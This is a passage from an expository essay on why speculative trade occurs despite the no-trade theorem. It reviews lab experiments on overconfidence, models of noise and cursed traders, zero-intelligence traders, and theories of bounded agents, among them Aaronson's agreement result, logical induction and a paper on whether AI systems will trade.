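The participants also made the same six decisions in a version where the accuracy of their clues depended on their puzzle scores. A score of zero gave a clue that was right half the time, and each correct answer added seven percentage points, up to 92%. Participants did the puzzles after making their trading decisions, so they had to guess how accurate their clues would be.

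In this version, overconfidence could justify a swap. Someone who thinks their own clue is right 75% of the time and the other player's is right 60% of the time would agree to swap even after correctly inferring that the clues conflict. Participants were overconfident overall, since 40% expected to beat the other player and only 22% expected to do worse.

When both clues were visible and only their own favoured a swap, 50% of people agreed to one, up from 32%. When only the other player's clue favoured it, about 11% did. People's tendency to give extra weight to their own clues looks like overconfidence, but it was not noticeably stronger among those who expected to outscore the other player by more (the estimated effect was 0.01, with a *p*-value of 0.74). Magnani and Oprea conclude that people pay more attention to clues based on their own skill.

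That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because they did not measure attention. They also measured each person's confidence with just two whole-number guesses, and such a rough measure would make a real effect look smaller. An earlier version of the experiment, in which people judged which of two colours was more common among 400 dots, seemed to support overconfidence as the explanation. But participants did not report how accurate they thought they were, so the results could not distinguish overconfidence from attention.

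The finding is compatible with some models of overconfident traders. In Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang's model, traders must give their own signals too much weight, as the participants did. The experiment casts doubt on the usual explanation for this, which is that traders think they are more skilled than others.

### What people expect others to do

The parameter γ is the inverse of λ in the quantal response formula, so a higher γ means more random choices. Magnani and Oprea used their estimates to calculate how much trade each shortcut would produce on its own. Failing to infer the other clue would make everyone with an unfavourable clue about their own item agree to swap. Random error would make about half of them agree, and overweighting one's own clue would make nobody agree.

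The result for random error is consistent with the finding that errors were too rare to make trading profitable. Other players' errors increase trade by reducing the expected loss from it, because people make errors more often when errors cost less. If the other player never made mistakes, the red owner with a blue clue would expect to lose 84 cents by agreeing to trade and, by the model's formula, would agree about 38% of the time. If both players make random errors, that expected loss shrinks to about a cent, and the red owner agrees about half the time.

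When all three shortcuts are present, removing one has little effect. People who began to infer the hidden clue would swap only about 6 percentage points less often, because random error would still lead many to agree. Removing random error would increase trade, because people would act more consistently on their mistaken belief that they gain by swapping.

Magnani and Oprea tested whether people take others' errors into account by comparing their model, in which people have correct expectations about others, with one in which everyone expects others always to follow their own clues. They measured fit by log-likelihood, where a number closer to zero is better. Their model scored −847 and the alternative −893, a gap of 46 points. On random data, their model's average advantage was only 11 points, so its greater flexibility does not explain the whole gap.

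However, a single decision seems to account for most of the gap, about 40 of the 46 points by the paper's formulas. When each player's clue favours their own item, the alternative model assumes the red owner is certain that the blue owner will refuse. The red owner's answer then can't affect the outcome, so the model predicts that half of red owners will agree. The model with correct expectations predicts about a third, and only 18% actually agreed. The comparison is therefore good evidence that people did not act as if they were certain of being refused, but weaker evidence that they accurately predicted how often others would make mistakes.

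### Small stakes and no feedback

The participants had little financial reason to think hard. Everyone received about $6 for taking part, but only one person in five could earn a bonus, which depended on one randomly chosen task out of twelve. If each task was equally likely to be chosen, any one game had a 1 in 60 chance of affecting someone's pay, so an average loss of 32 cents reduced expected pay by about half a cent.

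Magnani and Oprea's participants also had no chance to learn, because they made each decision once and did not find out how any swap had turned out. Their sessions lasted 13 minutes on average. Angrisani and colleagues' participants saw their results after every round, and their trading fell by about three-quarters when there was no commission and noise was low. Magnani and Oprea's 66% is therefore best compared with the start of that experiment, before participants had learned from their losses to be careful.

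Even that comparison is loose. The 66% is the share of people willing to swap after a clue that favoured swapping, while Angrisani and colleagues counted completed trades, which need two willing people. If 66% agree when their clue favours a swap and 16% when it does not, only about 16% of pairs would swap. The swap also had fixed terms, so participants could not protect themselves by asking for a better price, as those in Angrisani and colleagues' experiment learned to do.

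## What the theorem implies for modelling agents with limited reasoning

A model of speculative trade has to give up at least one of the theorem's premises. A modeller who gives up full rationality must decide what replaces it. Magnani and Oprea's participants made random errors, failed to infer what the other side knew, and gave their own information too much weight. Limited computation is another possibility. Two chess players looking at the same board have the same information but may disagree about who is winning because neither can work through every line of play.

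### Four replacements for full rationality

All four departures can produce trade, but they lead to different predictions about everything else.

| Departure | Volume | Who loses on average | Effect of more traders | Effect of making information public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Depends on how much noise the modeller assumes | Random traders, to informed ones | Total volume rises, but independent errors partly cancel out | Random traders carry on, and others trade only with them |
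| Missing inference | High | Cursed traders, to rational ones. If all are equally cursed, nobody loses before costs | Volume per trader does not shrink | Trade stops |
| Distorted weights | Moderate in small markets | Traders with the most distorted weights | Volume per trader usually shrinks toward zero | Trade continues, because people still weigh the same signals differently |
| Limited computation | Depends on which questions are still unsolved | Traders who miss patterns that others can compute | Prices become harder to beat, but the effect on volume is unclear | Publishing facts may change little, but publishing the worked-out answer ends the disagreement |

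Publishing the information is a good way to tell these apart. Suppose someone announces the signal *x* before each round of the Milgrom–Stokey bet. Fully cursed agents, who bet in half of their meetings without the announcement, then stop betting if they are even slightly risk-averse.

If instead 10% of agents are random and the rest are rational, the share of meetings that lead to a bet falls only from 14.5% to 9.1%. A rational agent 1 now accepts only at *x* = 1 and *x* = 4, where the chance of winning is 80% or 75%. The average random agent's loss therefore rises from 9 to 22.5 cents per meeting. If a dealer set the price, the same announcement would protect random traders, because the dealer would move the price to match the news.

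The right replacement therefore depends on the question. Random orders are good enough for studying how dealers set spreads, since a dealer sees the orders but not the reasons for them. They are a poor choice for predicting how a disclosure rule would affect trading volume, because random traders ignore the disclosed information.

### What plain noise leaves open

Noise is popular with modellers because it is easy to handle. In the bet, a single number, ε, describes all the random agents, and the modeller does not have to specify what they know or want. A little noise is also enough to produce trade, and in Ostrizek and Sartori's market it is enough for the traders to believe there is noise, even if there is none.

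But the amount of noise is whatever the modeller chooses. With no costs and an ε below 2/3, the share of meetings that lead to a bet is

0.1 + 0.4ε + 0.5ε².

An economist who saw bets in 20% of meetings could fit them with an ε of 0.2, and one who saw bets in 40% could use 0.47. Neither fit would be evidence of noise, because the model can match any share between 10% and 59%. Testing the model also requires seeing the agents' signals. An ε of 0.2 implies that a fifth of agents accept even when they know their chance of winning is only one in five. Experimenters can check this, but researchers using market data rarely can.

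Noise is also a poor guide to whether a tax or a ban on trading would do any good, because the model doesn't specify what a random agent wants. When ε is 0.1, a random agent bets in 37% of meetings and loses an average of 24 cents per bet. A ban would make the agent worse off if it stands for a gambler who gets 30 cents' worth of fun from each bet, but better off if it stands for someone acting on a false tip. Glosten and Milgrom's liquidity traders have goals, which avoids this problem but makes the model more complicated.

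Most models also assume that noise is independent of the asset's value. This assumption may be wrong even for traders who have no useful information. For example, some people buy shares in companies they have seen in the news, and success helps get a company into the news.

Suppose the noise orders in Kyle's single auction have a correlation of ρ with the asset's value, and everyone knows this. If ρ is positive, the insider expects noise traders to push the price in the same direction and so trades less. Solving the model as before gives

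λ = σ*v* / (σ*u* × √(4 − 3ρ²)).

With the earlier numbers (σ*v* of $10 and σ*u* of 1,000 shares), the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Insider's order for each dollar of mispricing | Noise traders' average loss | Share of the insider's information that the price reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 115 shares | $7,354 | 36% |
| 0 | 100 shares | $5,000 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 65 shares | $2,354 | 64% |

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the noise traders' losses slightly more than halving the amount of noise would. Monteiro and Tourky's proof that these losses cannot exceed $5,000 also depends on independence.

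### Zero-intelligence traders

In some markets, random traders do almost as well as people who are trying to make money. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes markets that led to Sunder's well-known 1993 paper with Dan Gode. Six buyers and six sellers traded an unnamed good in a double auction, where buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and they trade when a bid and an ask cross. Each seller had a private cost for each unit, such as $34 for the first and $46 for the second, and each buyer had private values. Supply and demand met at a price between $82 and $86.

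When the traders were business students, prices soon settled in the low eighties. Gode and Sunder then replaced the students with programs they called zero-intelligence traders. A selling program asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buying program bid a random amount between zero and its value. The programs had no memory and did not learn. Their prices varied more than the students' but still came close to the predicted range. The programs also captured about 99% of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same share as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

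The programs' only sensible rule was never to propose a price at which they would lose money. When Gode and Sunder removed the rule, prices looked much less like the students'. The rule ensures that every deal creates a gain, because a buyer and a seller can agree only if the good is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller.

The wrong people can still end up trading, but the rule limits how much this costs. Suppose a seller with no costs faces one buyer who values the good at $1 and a large crowd of buyers who value it at β dollars. Someone in the crowd will bid almost β. The $1 buyer bids a random amount between zero and $1, and so beats the crowd with probability 1 − β. The average gain in dollars is therefore

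(1 − β) × 1 + β × β = 1 − β + β²,

which is never less than 75 cents. If the crowd values the good at very little, it rarely wins, and if it values the good at almost $1, little is lost when it does. Sunder reports that the lower limit rises from 75% to 81% when sellers can post asks too.

The no-loss rule does not protect speculators. Gode and Sunder's buyers know what the good is worth to them, so they can follow the rule without thinking about anyone else. A share is worth the same to everyone, but nobody is sure how much, so a speculator has to apply the rule to an estimate. In the Milgrom–Stokey bet, this describes the naive agent, who accepts bad bets because the agent's estimate ignores what the other side's acceptance reveals.

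It also makes no sense to say that speculators capture 99% of the possible gains, because a pure bet creates no gains. If the agents are risk-averse, the best outcome is not to bet.

Prices may still be right. Sunder cites work with Karim Jamal on asset markets in which traders were uncertain about the state and had imperfect information. These markets reached the equilibrium that theory predicts for profit-maximising Bayesians, even when the traders used rules of thumb that psychologists know to be biased. A modeller who cares only about the final price may therefore be able to ignore how traders reason, but this would not work for predicting how much they trade or who loses.

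### Agents that can only repeat a pattern

In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) study a form of limited computation that they think describes AI systems such as language models, whose parameters stay fixed while they run. Two players each choose an endless sequence of moves at the start and then follow it. A player with finite memory must eventually repeat itself, so Li and Deng measure a player's computing power by the length of the block of moves it repeats. In their initial model, players must use all their power, so a player with a power of 3 repeats a block of exactly three moves. Payoffs are long-run averages.

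Li and Deng consider players whose power grows without limit while the relative difference in their power shrinks to zero. These players can get as close as they like to a Nash equilibrium in every finite two-player game if their powers always differ slightly, but in some games they cannot if their powers are identical.

They illustrate this with Matching Pennies, in which each player shows heads (H) or tails (T). Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose player 1 repeats HT and player 2 repeats HTT.

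| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | H | T | H | T | H | T |
| Player 2 | H | T | T | H | T | T |
| Winner | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Over six rounds, every move in player 1's block meets every move in player 2's block exactly once. Player 1 therefore cannot exploit the order of player 2's moves, only how often each one occurs. Player 2 shows tails two-thirds of the time, so by always showing tails player 1 could win two-thirds of the rounds instead of half, a gain of 1/6. Longer blocks can get closer to an even split. If player 1 repeated 50 heads and 50 tails, and player 2 repeated 50 heads and 51 tails, the most either could gain by switching would be 1/202.

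When the blocks have the same length, they line up in every cycle, so whatever block one player repeats, the other can choose one that wins every round. One of the players wins at most half the rounds, so that player can always gain at least 1/2 by switching. If players may also use blocks shorter than their maximum, the player with the longer block can always switch to the other's length. Li and Deng prove that in this case at least one player can always gain at least 1/3, whatever the players' powers.

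Li and Deng call the failure to reach equilibrium "trade" because they interpret it as endless changes of strategy. But the players in their model never change strategy, since they commit to a sequence at the start. They also do not exchange assets or have private information, so there is nothing to infer from another player's willingness to deal. Equilibrium does not rule out trade either, since the farmer and the baker can be in equilibrium when they agree on a price for grain.

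The result is better understood as a limit on how unpredictable players can be. If both players could toss a fair coin in each round, Matching Pennies would have an equilibrium no matter how little computing power they had. Li and Deng also warn that markets could stop functioning if AI systems with slightly different computing power always used all the power they had. That warning depends on treating equilibrium as the absence of trade, so the model gives little reason to expect markets to stop functioning.

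### How much conversation agreement takes

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson (2005) started from the conjecture that Aumann's theorem might also fail for people with limited time, because they could take too long to reach agreement, but he proved something close to the opposite.

Suppose two honest agents with a common prior take turns announcing their current estimates of a probability. Aaronson proves that they will come within *d* of each other, except with probability *f*, after at most

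1 / (*f* × *d*²)

messages. For a 90% chance of coming within 10 percentage points, they need at most 1,000 messages. For a 75% chance of coming within 25 points, they need at most 64. These limits do not depend on how much private information they have.

The proof tracks the average square of each agent's estimate. When an agent updates on the other's announcement, the new estimate uses at least as much information as the one just announced, so its average square is larger by exactly the average squared gap between the two. If the agents are still more than *d* apart with a probability of at least *f*, the message therefore adds more than *f* × *d*² to the average square. The average square of a probability cannot exceed 1, so there can be fewer than 1/(*f* × *d*²) such messages.

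In Aumann's four-state example, agent 2's first estimates have an average square of 1/3. After agent 1 hears them, agent 1's estimates have an average square of 3/8. The difference, 1/24, is the average squared gap between the two agents' estimates. The gap disappears when agent 2 hears agent 1's estimate.

The agents can reach agreement even if they announce only whether their estimate is well above, well below or close to that of an outsider who has heard the whole conversation. These rougher messages increase the maximum number of messages only by a constant factor. Offers to buy or sell at different prices convey similarly rough information, so honest traders might reach agreement by haggling. Real traders have less reason to be honest, because someone with good news about a share wants to buy it before the price rises.

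The calculations are a more serious obstacle than the conversation. Aaronson describes how agents who can only sample possible states could imitate perfect Bayesians closely enough to fool a referee. The computation required does not grow with the amount of private information, but giving the agents an even chance of coming within 50 percentage points of each other could still take more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ calls to the sampling and evaluation routines. According to *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), Aaronson reduces taking part in such a conversation to computing correct posteriors.

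*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists two open questions: when people can reach agreement with a reasonable amount of computation, and when the estimate they agree on is approximately correct. The number of messages can also become a problem if agents announce something other than a probability. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who tell each other which action they expect to be best. These agents can need an arbitrarily large amount of communication, even in games that another method could solve with little.

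Aaronson concluded that the amount of communication needed to reach agreement is not a major reason for disagreement, and that the common prior is the assumption to drop. His result also makes it harder to explain speculative trade by how much traders would have to communicate to agree.

### One reasoner as a market of programs

Aaronson's agents still start with a common prior over every possible state. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that does not need one. For example, the definition of π determines whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7, so a perfect Bayesian would give that claim a probability of 0 or 1. Someone who has not calculated the digit might reasonably say 10%. That person already has all the facts, so only more thinking can improve the estimate.

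Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each claim has a share that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and a probability of 10% means traders can buy or sell the share for 10 cents. The traders are computer programs whose running time each day is at most polynomial in the number of days so far. A separate process gradually proves theorems.

A reasoner that sets prices on mathematical claims passes Garrabrant and colleagues' test of rationality if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits at those prices while risking only a limited loss. Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" pays $1 if the claim is true. A reasoner that always priced the share at 50 cents would fail, because a program could buy one every day and, once the theorem was proved, gain 50 cents on each.

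Prices that pass the test can be computed as follows:

1. List all the programs, and let program *k* start trading on day *k*.
2. Make a copy of each program for every whole-dollar budget *b*. Scale down the copy's trades whenever it could lose more than *b*, and multiply them by a weight of 2^(−*k*−*b*).
3. Add up the weighted trades of all the copies.
4. On day *n*, choose prices at which the combined trade can gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars, whatever turns out to be true. At these prices the programs' orders roughly cancel out, except that the combined trade may buy at close to $1 or sell at close to zero.

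Suitable prices always exist because the programs' orders must change smoothly as prices change. The combined profit can never reach a dollar, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never does. The budgets and weights also limit the programs' combined losses to $2. No program can therefore make unlimited profits, because even its small weighted share would eventually push the combined profit above a dollar.

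The weights replace the common prior. They set how much influence each program starts with, so they work like a prior over strategies instead of states. The programs do not need to share beliefs, or even have any.

They can therefore trade with each other. Suppose one program with a weight of 1 orders 0.7 − *p* shares of an unproved claim at price *p*, and another with a weight of 1/2 orders 0.4 − *p*, where a negative order is a sale. Their weighted orders cancel at 60 cents. After weighting, the first program buys a tenth of a share from the second. If someone later proves the claim, the first gains 4 cents and the second loses 4.

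The two programs have no private information, but neither can work out in time whether the claim is true. Premise 4 of the no-trade theorem therefore fails, because it assumes agents know everything that follows from their information. The programs also do not have to consider why another program is willing to trade. A sophisticated program could treat prices as evidence, since programs can react to them, but the model does not require this.

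All this trading takes place inside one reasoner, so the profits and losses only determine how much each program influences its beliefs. Applying the model to a real market would mean treating the programs as people with their own money and goals. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". They prove that no computer program can calculate in advance how long the reasoner will take to become confident of each provable claim. Two reasoners with different lists of programs would eventually agree on everything that their shared axioms can prove or refute, but nobody could calculate a general limit on how long this would take.

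### Bounded agents that learn to refuse bets

Logical induction is a theory of beliefs, but traders also have to make decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer develop a related theory of choice in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). They argue that perfect logical knowledge can be contradictory as well as unrealistic. Suppose an agent can take 50 cents or a box. The box contains a dollar if the agent's program chooses the 50 cents, and nothing if it chooses the box. If the agent knew in advance which option it would choose, it would prefer the other. Two traders trying to predict each other can face a similar problem.

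Oesterheld and colleagues' agents face an endless series of decisions. They consider many hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a payoff. An agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, the agent does not on average expect more than it earns.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent keeps testing it. The agent can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the payoffs in these tests fall further and further short of what it promised.

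Agents of this kind learn to earn at least as much, on average, as they would from any option that guarantees a fixed payoff. Refusing a bet guarantees zero, so if two of them repeatedly face the Milgrom–Stokey bet, each must average at least zero in the long run. One side's gain is the other's loss, so both must average exactly zero.

If each agent now pays 5 cents per bet, together they lose 10 cents every time they bet. Neither can average less than zero, so the share of meetings that lead to a bet must shrink to zero. This holds for any fixed fee, even if the agents face a different zero-sum bet each time, provided the stakes are bounded. They may never stop betting completely, because they have to keep testing hypotheses under which they would profit, but they run these tests less and less often.

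This result resembles Fudenberg and Levine's, but the agents do not have to face the same situation repeatedly, and they can have very limited computing power. The theory gives no estimate of how long learning takes, so costly speculation could last for a long time. A modeller who wants it to last forever has to add something else, such as a steady supply of newcomers.
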